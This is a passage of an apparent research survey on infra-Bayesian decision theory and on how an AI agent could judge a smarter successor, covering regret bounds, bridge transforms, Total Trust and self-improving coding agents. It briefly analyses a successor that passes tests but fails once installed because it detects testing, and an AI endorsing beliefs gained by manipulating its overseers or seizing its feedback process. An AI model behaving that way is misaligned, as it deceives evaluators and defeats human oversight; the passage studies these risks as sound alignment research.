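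The guarantee may be very weak. The set of all distributions contains the true one, but it guarantees nothing better than the worst possible outcome. A useful hypothesis has to exclude enough distributions to give a stronger guarantee, without excluding the true one. One critic doubts that finding such a hypothesis is much easier than finding a true hypothesis, and suspects that infra-Bayesian hypotheses would also need an unfeasible amount of detail to work well.

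*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example of how a set can protect an agent from a better-informed opponent. There are two yes-no questions, and each has a probability of 1/2 that the answer is yes. Omega chooses which question to ask. The agent can refuse to bet, or can bet on an answer and win $1.10 if it is right or lose $1 if it is wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet doesn't affect the answer, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega knows the answers and can predict Bob's bets, so it picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his average result is

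$$\tfrac14 \times 1.10 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475$$

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Every bet has a negative payoff in the worst case, so she refuses them all and loses nothing.

The example assumes that Omega can predict coin tosses too. If Ingrid could secretly toss a coin after hearing the question, and answer yes for heads and no for tails, she would be right half the time and gain 5 cents per bet on average. A predecessor might face a similar opponent if a cleverer program could choose which of its results to show.

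### Updating without abandoning the plan

The obvious way to update a set of distributions, updating each one separately, can make an agent abandon a plan it still has good reason to follow.

Suppose a machine lights up green or red. Green pays 10. After red, the agent can take 4 or open a box that contains either 10 or nothing. The agent's set contains two distributions and their averages. In "mostly green", the light is green with probability 0.9, and the box is always empty after red. In "always red", the light is always red, and the box is full with probability 0.6. Before it sees the light, the agent compares two plans:

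| Plan after a red light | Mostly green | Always red | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 4 | 9.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Open the box | 9 | 6 | 6 |

The agent plans to open the box, and then the light turns red. If it updates each distribution separately, opening the box has a worst case of 0, under "mostly green", so the agent takes the 4 instead. Before the light turned red, it would have wanted to commit to its plan, so it had a reason to modify itself.

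Kosoy and Appel avoid this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. The scale $\lambda$ records how likely the distribution made the observations so far. The offset $b$ records the expected utility from the cases that those observations have ruled out. The agent then values an action at the lowest value of

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_P[u] + b$$

After the red light, "mostly green" has a scale of 0.1 and an offset of 9, and "always red" has a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. Opening the box is still worth 9 under "mostly green" and 6 under "always red", so the agent opens it as planned. Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in different mathematical language.

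This removes one reason for self-modification, much as updateless decision theory does. The agent still gives weight to the green light after seeing a red one, so it needs to know what it would have earned in cases that didn't happen.

Kosoy uses a related trick for predictors, such as the one in Newcomb's problem. The agent's set allows the predictor to make any prediction, but the agent assumes that it would get infinite utility if it proved a prediction wrong. An infinitely good outcome is never the worst case, so the agent chooses the policy that is best if the predictor is right. If the predictor is perfect, the agent never sees anything that conflicts with this assumption.

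The method fails when the agent never faces the situation that the prediction is about. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large box only if it expects that the agent would leave the small box behind after seeing the large one full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the large box empty. The agent then never sees the large box full, so it can't prove the prediction wrong.

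### Regret against a guarantee

An infra-Bayesian agent's regret compares the reward it received with the reward it could have guaranteed if it had known from the start which hypothesis contains the true distributions, but not which distributions those are.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied this for a repeated choice between options, which learning theorists call arms. In each round the agent picks an arm $x$. An adversary then picks any distribution that the true hypothesis $h^*$ allows for that arm, and the agent sees an outcome $y$ and gets a reward $r(x,y)$. The best guaranteed reward per round is

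$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r(x,y)]$$

The agent's regret after $T$ rounds is $TV^*$ minus its expected total reward. If the true hypothesis guarantees 0.6 per round, an agent with an expected total reward of 590 over 1,000 rounds has a regret of 10, even if some other choice of arms would have earned 900.

Kosoy showed that an agent's regret can grow roughly as the square root of the number of rounds $T$ for some natural kinds of hypotheses, so its average regret per round tends to zero. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) derives more general bounds from how much an agent could lose against hypotheses that closely resemble its current estimate.

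Those results don't limit how much computing the agent needs. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case in which a reasonably fast algorithm achieves the same growth rate. In their setting, each hypothesis is a list of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. A simplified version of the algorithm keeps a region of outcomes for which it has evidence. It picks the arm with the best worst case over that region, plays it for a block of rounds, and enlarges the region if the average outcome falls outside it. The region starts small, so the agent begins optimistically, learns about worse outcomes only when the adversary produces them, and never needs to learn about the rest.

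The simplified algorithm's regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, and the full algorithm's as $\sqrt{T}$. After a million rounds, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so those versions probably have no efficient learner. Each round of a bandit problem offers the same arms as the one before, so these results don't cover a successor that permanently changes the agent's options.

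### Learning about mathematics by running programs

The agent described so far learns only from the outside world. In Turing reinforcement learning, Kosoy also gives it a general-purpose computer. The agent can choose a program, run it, and treat its output as an observation. Kosoy later renamed such agents "metacognitive", because "reinforcement learning" suggests that an agent can safely learn everything by trial and error.

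The agent needs sets of distributions here too, because the correct list of every program's output isn't computable and so matches none of its computable hypotheses.

Kosoy's argument for the computer involves two programs that always give the same output. $P_1$ is short but slow, and $P_2$ is long but fast. Suppose that each day a warehouse receives a code, and $P_1$ determines from the code whether a van will come. The agent has ten seconds to decide whether to prepare for the van, but $P_1$ takes two minutes to run, while $P_2$ takes one second.

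Suppose also that $P_1$ is 20 bits long and $P_2$ is 2,000 bits long, that the agent gives more weight to shorter programs, and that each day provides about one bit of evidence. The agent can learn in about 20 days that $P_1$ determines when the van comes, but can't use this knowledge in time. It could use the hypothesis that $P_2$ determines when the van comes, but learning that from the vans alone would take about 2,000 days, or five and a half years.

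With a computer, the agent can learn about $P_2$ in its free time by running both programs on old codes and comparing their outputs. At two minutes per comparison, 2,000 comparisons take less than three days. The agent then combines the physical fact that $P_1$ determines when the van comes with the mathematical fact that $P_1$ and $P_2$ agree. Together, these facts are as useful as the hypothesis about $P_2$, and the agent has them after less than a month. Its forecasts of the vans also improve overnight without any new observation of a van.

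The argument counts only observations and leaves out the work of finding $P_2$. An agent couldn't test all $2^{2000}$ strings of 2,000 bits. Comparing outputs also doesn't prove that the programs agree on codes the agent hasn't tried. Kosoy proposes the general idea as a goal for a theory, not as a theorem. The goal is that an agent should be able to exploit a combination of a mathematical and a physical hypothesis once it has enough computations for the complexity of the first and enough physical observations for the complexity of the second.

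### Comparing successors by their worst cases

A successor is a program, so an agent with a computer can learn about it by running it. The agent starts with a set of probability distributions that allows many outputs, narrows the set as it sees some of the outputs, and compares the successor's worst case with its own. To work out what would follow if the successor output 1, the agent keeps only the distributions that give every other output zero probability.

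Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 orders to place. The predecessor would get 55 percent of them right, and it could install a program $S$ instead. At first the predecessor knows nothing about $S$. In the worst case $S$ gets every order wrong, so the predecessor doesn't install it. The predecessor then runs $S$ on 600 of the orders and finds that $S$ gets 580 right. Even if $S$ gets the other 400 wrong, it will score 58 percent, so the predecessor should install it.

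The guarantee is sound, but the predecessor had to work out most of what $S$ would do. The Vingean principle requires it to trust $S$ without working that out. To do so, it needs a hypothesis that connects the orders it has checked to those it hasn't, such as "$S$ gets at least 70 of every 100 orders right". This hypothesis guarantees 70 percent without specifying which orders will be right, and the predecessor can test it on a sample.

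But suppose the predecessor also considers it possible that $S$ does well in tests and gets every order wrong once installed. Tests can't distinguish this from the 70 percent hypothesis if $S$ can tell when it is being tested. If the predecessor puts both possibilities in the same set, the worst case is zero, so it will never install $S$. If it treats them as separate hypotheses and gives the bad one a probability of 0.1, it values $S$ at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and installs it. If it leaves the bad possibility out, it expects at least 0.7, but it has no guarantee if $S$ does behave this way. The maximin rule doesn't determine which of these three options the predecessor should choose.

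Testing must also be safe. Kosoy suggests assuming that running most programs has no irreversible harmful side effects. This assumption is reasonable for a program that sorts a list, but much less so for a successor that is smarter than the agent testing it.

Filan asked Kosoy in 2022 whether the theory would help with self-improvement. She answered that an agent that can handle non-realizability and reason about computations can also reason about building an agent smarter than itself. She said such questions are in some sense "already covered" by infra-Bayesianism and Turing reinforcement learning. She has since sketched a formal model of recursive self-improvement for these agents. But there seems to be no published theorem showing that such an agent will choose a smarter successor well, or that it won't want to remove its own infra-Bayesian reasoning. The regret bounds for bandits don't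 imply either result.

### Deciding which programs a universe runs

An agent with a computer may still describe the world only through its own observations. Kosoy thinks this makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. To an agent that thinks in terms of pixels, the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black is only slightly more complicated than the ordinary laws. A physicist would reject it because nothing in physics makes that camera special.

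Describing goals in terms of observations also makes it hard to compare a predecessor's goals with its successor's. If one has a camera and the other only a microphone, their goals concern different observations, and it isn't clear what it would mean for them to be the same.

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, since renamed formal computational realism, describes the universe from the outside. Each hypothesis is a set-valued joint belief about pairs from $\Phi \times \Gamma$, where an element of $\Phi$ describes a whole physical universe across space and time, and an element of $\Gamma$ lists every program's output. The universe and the outputs are linked, because the number on a computer's screen should match the output of the program it is running. All such agents can have goals of the same form, about what programs output and which programs run.

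To test whether a universe runs a program, you suppose that the program outputs 0, then suppose that it outputs 1, and compare the physical worlds that the hypothesis predicts. If they look the same, nothing physical depends on the output, so you have no reason to think the program is running. If they have nothing in common, the universe must be running it. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.8 if the program outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1. The overlap between the two distributions is

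$$\min(0.8,\,0.3) + \min(0.2,\,0.7) = 0.5$$

so the program is running with a probability of at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

An agent that knows its source code can use this test to locate itself in the universe. If the universe runs the agent's code with a red room as input, the agent should expect to see a red room. The number of copies doesn't matter, because the test shows only whether the code runs on that input. A predecessor could apply the same test to a successor's code to find out which of the predecessor's actions would lead to that code running.

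The bridge transform applies the test to every program at once. It takes a belief about $\Phi \times \Gamma$ and adds a subset of $\Gamma$ containing the lists of outputs compatible with the physical facts. If every list in the subset gives 63 as the output of a program that multiplies 7 by 9, the universe has run that program.

The original bridge transform produced beliefs that always allowed for more programs running than the physical facts required, even every program. An agent that prepares for the worst and wants a program not to run would therefore have to assume that it was running, whatever the agent did. In effect, the agent could never prefer that a program not run, so it would have no reason to stop a harmful successor. Kosoy and Appel called this the monotonicity principle, and Kosoy described it as a bizarre constraint on values.

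Kosoy devised a repair called the conservative bridge transform, published in 2025. It starts from the possibilities in which as few programs run as the hypothesis allows, and adds only what consistency requires. A belief can now imply that a program isn't running, so an agent can want to stop it.

Oddly, under the repair, learning more can introduce a possibility that the agent had excluded. An agent that knows nothing about how computations relate to physics becomes certain that the two are unconnected. If it then learns which list of outputs is correct, it concludes that the universe has computed those outputs.

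Kosoy told Filan that researchers could start studying self-improvement without physicalism. Physicalist agents also had no learning theory at the time of the repair. Nobody had found a definition of regret under which they could learn, let alone proved a bound on it.

### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles simple decisions with finitely many outcomes, in which its actions don't change the situation it faces next. It has no computer of its own to experiment with, and it doesn't choose successors.

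An infra-Bayesian belief can contain infinitely many distributions, but the worst case always occurs at one of its corners, so the program stores only the corners, each with its scale and offset. It can combine hypotheses by giving them weights, as a Bayesian would, or by putting them in one set without weights. In each round it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, acts on the policy whose worst-case value is highest, and updates the corners with the rule described above.

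When the agent's belief had only one corner, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test environments. The researchers then gave the agent two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always chose arm 2 because it had the better worst case.

A Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesians that were certain of one corner of the allowed range, some of which chose arm 1. The infra-Bayesian agent never switched to arm 1, even if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards. They defend this by arguing that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent switched.

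In the researchers' version of Newcomb's problem, the small box contains $1 and the large one contains $10 or nothing. Taking only the large box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, and the agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. The researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative experiment involved a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The regret figures imply that this chance was 1 percent per pull, and that each run lasted 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent put safe and risky worlds in one set without weights. The Bayesian agents in this table always took the action with the highest expected reward:

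| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with the right prior. It did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior when most worlds were risky, but its median regret was about 100 times higher than the Bayesian's when most worlds were safe. Preparing for the worst case wouldn't have protected it if its designers hadn't thought of the trap and included it in the agent's set.

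Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas the bound that Kosoy and Pathak proved for their special case grows with the square root of that number. They also haven't shown that the program can handle many hypotheses or plan several steps ahead.

### Whether the agent respects logic

In an online discussion with Kosoy, Demski objected that infra-Bayesian agents don't "respect logic". An agent that respects logic gives a probability of 1 to statements with a sufficiently short proof and 0 to those with a sufficiently short refutation. Nothing in infra-Bayesianism requires this, and Demski didn't see how to add it.

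This could matter when an agent chooses a successor. Suppose a predecessor has a short proof that $S$ never orders more than 500 items. If the predecessor respects logic, it rules out an order for 600. An infra-Bayesian predecessor rules it out only if its hypotheses connect proofs with what programs do, and only if it has learned from running programs that the connection is reliable. Until then, its worst case may include an order for 600, so it may reject a safe successor.

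Kosoy asked for a specific scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it didn't respect logic. Demski replied that he didn't have one and wasn't claiming that such agents would make bad decisions. A learning agent may eventually drop any hypothesis that leads it to choose badly. Demski objected that a theory of this kind reveals less about what good reasoning is, because any logical reasoning would take place inside the agent's hypotheses, where the theory doesn't describe it.

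Kosoy also questioned the standard that logical inductors meet. She saw no reason to worry that a trader could exploit an agent's beliefs if the agent would never get to make those trades. She thought rules for good beliefs should come from what helps an agent act well. Demski accepted that this was a weakness, but thought arguments about traders had led to too many useful results to ignore.

Demski's main example in favour of logical induction was the procrastination paradox. He argued informally that an agent using a logical inductor would eventually press the button. Kosoy wanted a rigorous theorem, and doubted that a theory of rationality has to allow goals with no time limit.

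Demski suspected that a broader theory could include both approaches. A logical inductor gives each share a single price, but a market can have one price for buying and a higher one for selling. A set of probabilities produces such a gap. The agent that thinks the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.45 would pay up to 3 for a ticket that pays 10 if it rains, but wouldn't sell one for less than 4.5. Demski didn't know what kind of theory could combine these price gaps with beliefs that change as the agent thinks.

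## Can an agent evaluate a successor smarter than itself?

Suppose an agent can bet on whether a slow program will output yes or no. It wins 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. It is 60 percent sure that the output will be yes, so betting on yes is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. For 0.1, it could instead install a successor that would place the bet. If the agent thinks the successor has a 90 percent chance of being right, installing it is worth

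$$(0.9 - 0.1) - 0.1 = 0.7$$

This calculation respects the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't need to know which way the successor will bet. Installing the successor would still be better if its chance of being right were less than 90 percent, as long as it was above 65 percent. At 65 percent, installing it is worth $(0.65 - 0.35) - 0.1 = 0.2$, the same as not installing it. But the agent does need some reason to believe the chance is that high, and the reasons it can have depend on what makes the successor smarter.

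### Four ways of being smarter

A successor might share the predecessor's beliefs and simply have more computing time. Suppose the predecessor thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the successor will have time to run the whole program, whatever the output is. If it does, it will know the answer. If it doesn't, it will bet on yes, as the predecessor would have done. Its chance of being right is therefore

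$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.9$$

A proof-based agent can evaluate this successor if it can prove that the successor runs the program correctly. A logical inductor can do so if the successor is its own later self. An agent with a reflective oracle could find the answer at once, so it wouldn't need the successor. The tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 is less useful here, because it assumes that the agent already values its later choice at its full worth.

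A successor might instead have more information. Suppose it will see a clue that points to the right answer 90 percent of the time. The predecessor thinks there is a 58 percent chance that the clue will point to yes, which would make the successor about 93 percent sure of yes. If the clue points to no, the successor will be about 86 percent sure of no. It will follow the clue in both cases, and so be right 90 percent of the time. This calculation uses only the agent's own probabilities, so any agent that maximizes expected utility can do it, including an updateless one. The calculation is harder for an agent that relies on proofs from an untrusted suggester, because the suggester can withhold the clue.

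A better prior is much harder to recognize, because the predecessor has to judge it by its own prior. Suppose the successor has the same evidence and computing time but gives yes a probability of only 0.1. If the predecessor knows this and stays at 0.6, it expects the successor to bet on no and lose, so it values the successor at $(0.4 - 0.6) - 0.1 = -0.3$. The problem is general because, as Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deference Done Better*, any agent expects its own probabilities to be more accurate than any other particular set under the standard measures of accuracy. The predecessor can want the successor's prior only if it treats the successor's opinion as evidence about the answer.

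A better choice rule makes no difference to this bet, because any sensible rule bets on the more likely answer. A better rule does matter in cases like Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent can see the advantage of one-boxing if it considers the problem early enough. A Gödel machine can adopt a new rule if it can prove that the rule is better. An updateless agent doesn't want another rule, at least in the problems that the tiling theorems cover.

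A BRIA can handle all four kinds of successor because it checks only whether the successor delivers the promised reward, but it needs a long series of decisions. An infra-Bayesian agent can handle any successor whose performance one of its hypotheses guarantees.

### Reasons to believe in the 90 percent

A proof can support part of the figure. In the example with more computing time, the predecessor can prove that the successor will be right if it finishes. The 75 percent chance of finishing needs other support, unless the predecessor can also prove a limit on the program's running time. The predecessor can prove even less about a successor that guesses well from experience. Demski writes in a comment on *Seeking Collaborators* that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach for related reasons. He would rather prove properties of a whole system, using probabilities, than prove that each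 action is safe.

Self-trust can supply the figure if the successor is the predecessor's later self. Suppose the predecessor expects that, by the time it has to bet, it will be either 90 percent sure of yes or 90 percent sure of no. By the self-trust theorem, a logical inductor roughly agrees in advance with whichever opinion it will have, so it expects to be right 90 percent of the time. Its present opinion then determines how likely each bet is. It must give a 62.5 percent chance to betting on yes, because

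$$0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.375 \times 0.1 = 0.6$$

But the theorem gives no reason to expect the later self to be so sure. The predecessor would have to learn that from experience with similar programs.

The most obvious evidence is a track record. If the successor was right about 90 of 100 similar programs, its true accuracy is probably within about 6 points of 90 percent, and so well above 65 percent. But the predecessor can score the successor only on programs whose outputs it eventually learns, which are likely to be the quicker ones. If the successor is right about 98 percent of quick programs and 60 percent of slow ones, tests on quick programs would put its value at 0.86. On a slow program it would be worth only 0.1, and the predecessor would do better to place the bet itself. This matters less for problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, the predecessor can check the factors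 of a large number by multiplying them together.

An infra-Bayesian agent can admit that it doesn't know the exact figure. If all it knows is that the successor's accuracy lies between 55 and 95 percent, the worst case is

$$(0.55 - 0.45) - 0.1 = 0$$

so the agent places the bet itself and expects 0.2. A Bayesian who used the midpoint, 75 percent, would value the successor at 0.4 and install it. If more tests raised the lower limit to 70 percent, the successor would be worth at least 0.3 and both agents would install it. The comparison also depends on whether the infra-Bayesian agent is as cautious about itself. If its own chance of being right might be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent, its own bet has a worst case of 0 too, and the two options tie.

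### When to adopt an expert's opinion

Philosophers have studied a closely related question, which is when one person should defer to the opinions of another. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a well-known answer in 1984, the reflection principle. Let $\pi$ be the predecessor's probabilities and $P$ the successor's, whatever they turn out to be. The predecessor satisfies the principle if

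$$\pi(\,\cdot \mid P = \rho) = \rho$$

for every set of probabilities $\rho$ that the successor might have. In other words, if it learned that the successor was 90 percent sure of yes, it would become 90 percent sure of yes too.

Van Fraassen meant the principle to apply to a person's own future opinions. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski notes that logical inductors satisfy a slightly weaker version, but he thinks the principle is unrealistic for people. He wouldn't defer to his future self a year from now about what he had for lunch yesterday, or to himself when drunk.

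An AI that endorsed all its future beliefs could be dangerous. It would shut down today if it knew that people would conclude tomorrow that it should have, which seems very safe. But it would also endorse beliefs that resulted from manipulating those people into approving of the manipulation, or from taking over the process that gives it feedback. The betting agent has a simpler version of this problem. If someone is about to overwrite its memory so that it becomes 99 percent sure of yes, the reflection principle requires it to be 99 percent sure of yes now. Demski answers that an agent should endorse a later belief only if it arises through a process the agent regards as legitimate.

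Dorst and colleagues have another objection to the reflection principle, which applies even when the expert is excellent. Suppose the successor will be 90 percent sure of yes if the answer is yes, and 80 percent sure of no if the answer is no. The successor will always bet on the right side, but the predecessor can't satisfy the principle. If the predecessor learns that the successor is 90 percent sure of yes, it can work out that the answer is yes, so it should be certain, while the principle requires it to be only 90 percent sure.

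The successor could draw the same conclusion if it knew its own probabilities, but it is unsure of them. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the answer is no, and therefore a 10 percent chance that its own probability for no is 80 percent. Dorst and colleagues call an expert modest if it is uncertain about its own probabilities in this way. Modesty is hard to avoid for an agent that has probabilities about its own probabilities. Christiano and his co-authors showed that even an ideal agent of this kind can't know its own probabilities exactly.

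Some philosophers have responded by weakening the principle. Under New Reflection, the predecessor adopts the opinion the successor would have if it also learned its own probabilities. This permits deference to the modest successor, but also to a terrible one. Suppose the successor will assign only 20 percent probability to the right answer, whether that is yes or no. It will always bet on the wrong side, so installing it is worth −1.1. New Reflection still holds, because the successor could work out the right answer if it learned its own probabilities.

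### Deferring opinions and deferring decisions

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert decide. In their terms, the predecessor values the successor's opinions if, for every set of options, it expects to do at least as well by letting the successor's probabilities determine the choice as by picking any option itself.

They then look for a condition on beliefs that amounts to the same thing. Their condition, Total Trust, is that for every quantity $X$ and every number $t$,

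$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}_P[X] \ge t\big] \ge t$$

If the predecessor learns that the successor estimates a quantity to be at least $t$, the predecessor's own estimate must then be at least $t$. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors has nearly this form, but it applies to logical sentences, uses a blurred threshold, and holds only in the limit.

Their main theorem is that the predecessor values the successor's opinions if and only if it totally trusts them. With two options, it is easy to prove that total trust implies valuing the successor's opinions. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the values of the options. The successor takes the first only if its estimate of $X - Y$ is at least 0. By Total Trust, the predecessor then also expects $X - Y$ to be at least 0, so it agrees with the choice. The same argument works when the successor takes the other option.

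For the other half, suppose that Total Trust fails because the predecessor expects $X$ to be only 0.3 in the cases where the successor's estimate is at least 0.5. If the successor can choose between $X$ and a guaranteed payoff just below 0.5, it will take $X$ in exactly those cases, where the predecessor would prefer the guaranteed payoff.

The condition has to cover quantities because trusting the successor about each separate proposition isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues found an example by computer. The predecessor gives three possible worlds probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 percent. A gamble pays 29 in the first world and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third, so the predecessor expects to lose 0.26. The successor will have one of three opinions, under which it expects to gain 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6. So it is certain to accept a gamble that the predecessor would refuse, even though the predecessor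 trusts it about every proposition, including when the predecessor supposes that some other proposition is true.

Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the successor's estimates to be at least as accurate as the predecessor's on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A single measure isn't enough, because a successor can have a better average score and still make worse decisions. Suppose the predecessor thinks a parcel will come on Monday with probability 0.4, on Tuesday with probability 0.1, and later with probability 0.5. The successor will be 90 percent sure of Monday if the parcel comes on either Monday or Tuesday, and otherwise will have the same opinion as the predecessor. By the predecessor's calculation, the successor's average squared error about Monday will be 0.165, compared with 0.24 for its own. But if a ticket costs 0.85 and pays 1 if the parcel comes on Monday, the successor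 will buy it whenever it is 90 percent sure. The predecessor expects it to be right only 80 percent of those times, and so to lose 0.05 per ticket on average.

Dorst and colleagues also worked out which experts deserve this trust. First, the predecessor's probabilities must be an average of the opinions that the successor might have. This condition fails if the predecessor is 60 percent sure of yes but knows that the successor will end up at least 70 percent sure. Second, each opinion that the successor might have must lie between the opinions it considers possible for itself and what it would think if it learned which of them it actually had. The good modest successor passes because its 90 percent lies between 20 and 100, while the terrible one fails because its 20 percent doesn't lie between 80 and 100.

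### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem concerns the successor's beliefs, not its goals. Dorst and colleagues score every option by the predecessor's utility and assume the expert's probabilities will be used to maximize that utility. A successor with the opposite goal would use its 90 percent accuracy to lose the bet, and installing it would be worth −0.9. A predecessor that isn't sure which goal the successor has should install it only if the chance that they share a goal is at least 69 percent. Perfect accuracy would lower this threshold only to 65 percent.

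Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats goals and ability as separate requirements for handing AIs the work of building their successors. The AIs must not be scheming against people, and they must be sufficiently aligned and effective at tasks such as aligning the next generation. Total Trust can help with at most the second requirement.

The theorem also assumes that delegating the decision doesn't change how likely the possible worlds are. This rules out a predictor that reads the successor's program before filling the boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the theorem can't show the benefit of a better choice rule. It also assumes that delegating doesn't reduce the payoff. A successor that is right 62 percent of the time is slightly more accurate than a predecessor that is right 60 percent of the time, but if delegating subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, the expected payoff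 is 0.14, less than if the predecessor decided.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem connects trusting the successor's estimates with being willing to leave every decision to it, but gives no reason for either. If the predecessor doesn't trust the estimates, the theorem implies only that there is some decision it would rather make itself. The predecessor still needs proofs, experience or tests to give it a reason for trust.

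Most deference is limited to certain questions, as when people trust weather forecasters about rain but not about share prices. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that a similar theorem holds for trust about a single question, but they have proved only that preferring the expert's decisions implies trusting the expert's estimates.

*Local Trust*, an online article based on their work, gives an example of such limited trust. Alice will be 100, 75, 25 or 0 percent sure of rain. If you learn that she is at least 75 percent sure, your own probability of rain becomes 75 percent. If you learn she is exactly 75 percent sure, it becomes only 70 percent, because she is slightly overconfident in that case. If you must choose before hearing her forecast, you should still let her place your bets on rain. But you would do even better to hear the forecast and then decide. At 75 percent, for instance, she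 would pay 72 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, but you would decline because the ticket is worth only 70 cents to you.

Even a predecessor that trusts its successor may do better to keep it as an adviser than to be replaced by it. For this to work, the predecessor needs time to hear the advice and enough ability to use it. If the job requires a thousand decisions a second, the predecessor has to delegate most of them.

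### A successor's own successors

Suppose the agent will face ten bets like this one. A successor that is 90 percent accurate and never improves is worth 10 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 7.9. A successor that is 85 percent accurate is worth less on the first bet, but if it spends another 0.1 after that bet to build a successor that is 99 percent accurate, the ten bets are worth 0.7 + 9 × 0.98 − 0.2 = 9.32. So the agent also has to judge how good the successor will be at building successors.

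Wang and colleagues found that present performance is a poor guide to this. They studied coding agents built around language models. The agents could edit their own code, including prompts and tools, but not the models' weights. Each experiment began with one agent and built a family tree of its descendants. At each step, a search method could either have an agent write a modified version of itself or test an agent on another programming task.

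Two earlier methods, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine, mostly build on agents with high test scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools an agent's test results with those of all its descendants. If an agent passed 4 of 10 tests and its two children passed 7 of 10 and 8 of 10, its pooled score is 19 out of 30. An agent that passed 6 of 10 but whose two children passed 3 of 10 each has a lower pooled score, 12 out of 30.

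After each run, Wang and colleagues looked up the best average score that any of an agent's descendants had achieved. They then measured how well each method's way of judging agents correlated with it, giving more weight to agents with more test results:

| Method | Judges an agent by | Correlation on SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
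| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its family's pooled score | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The highest correlation between an agent's own score and its best descendant's performance was 0.44, so the agent's score accounts for at most about 20 percent of the variation in that performance. To avoid circularity, the researchers excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant from each pooled score.

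The advantage of pooling is less clear than it appears in the table. When the researchers gave every agent equal weight, the correlations on SWE-bench Verified were 0.51 for the new method and 0.44 and 0.41 for the others, though the gap on Polyglot grew. They also measured each method on the tree it had grown, so the correlations are for different sets of agents.

The resulting agents also improved. The new method raised the score on the 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40 to 56.7 percent after 800 tests, compared with 53.3 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50 percent for SICA. The lead is small, since these scores correspond to 34, 32 and 30 tasks. The new method used 517 hours of processor time, less than half the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231. In a larger experiment on all 500 tasks, it raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent.

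Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine if it knew how well each agent's best descendant would perform. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests can be repeated without changing anything, and that finding proofs uses no resources. The original Gödel machine, however, cannot start over, and mistakes it makes along the way count against it.

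A new agent has no descendants, so its pooled score is just its own score. The method estimates how good an agent is at building successors by letting it build some and testing them. That works in a sandbox that the experimenters can reset, but a predecessor that must choose its replacement once, with no trial run, has only the candidate's own score, which is a less reliable guide.

### Whether computational uncertainty is the bottleneck

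AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors. At the companies that develop them, they write much of the code.

Cole Wyeth, who worked on the paper about reflective oracles and unknown games, argues in *Considering the Relevance of Computational Uncertainty for AI Safety* (November 2025) that this work doesn't need theories of computational uncertainty. Wyeth thinks the usual argument for them made sense when researchers imagined an AI written in fairly readable code, which would improve itself by understanding and rewriting that code. Such an AI would write computations whose results it couldn't predict, and it would need a reason to trust them. But today's AI systems are trained neural networks with up to trillions of parameters. An AI doing the engineering would probably train a new network instead of editing its own.

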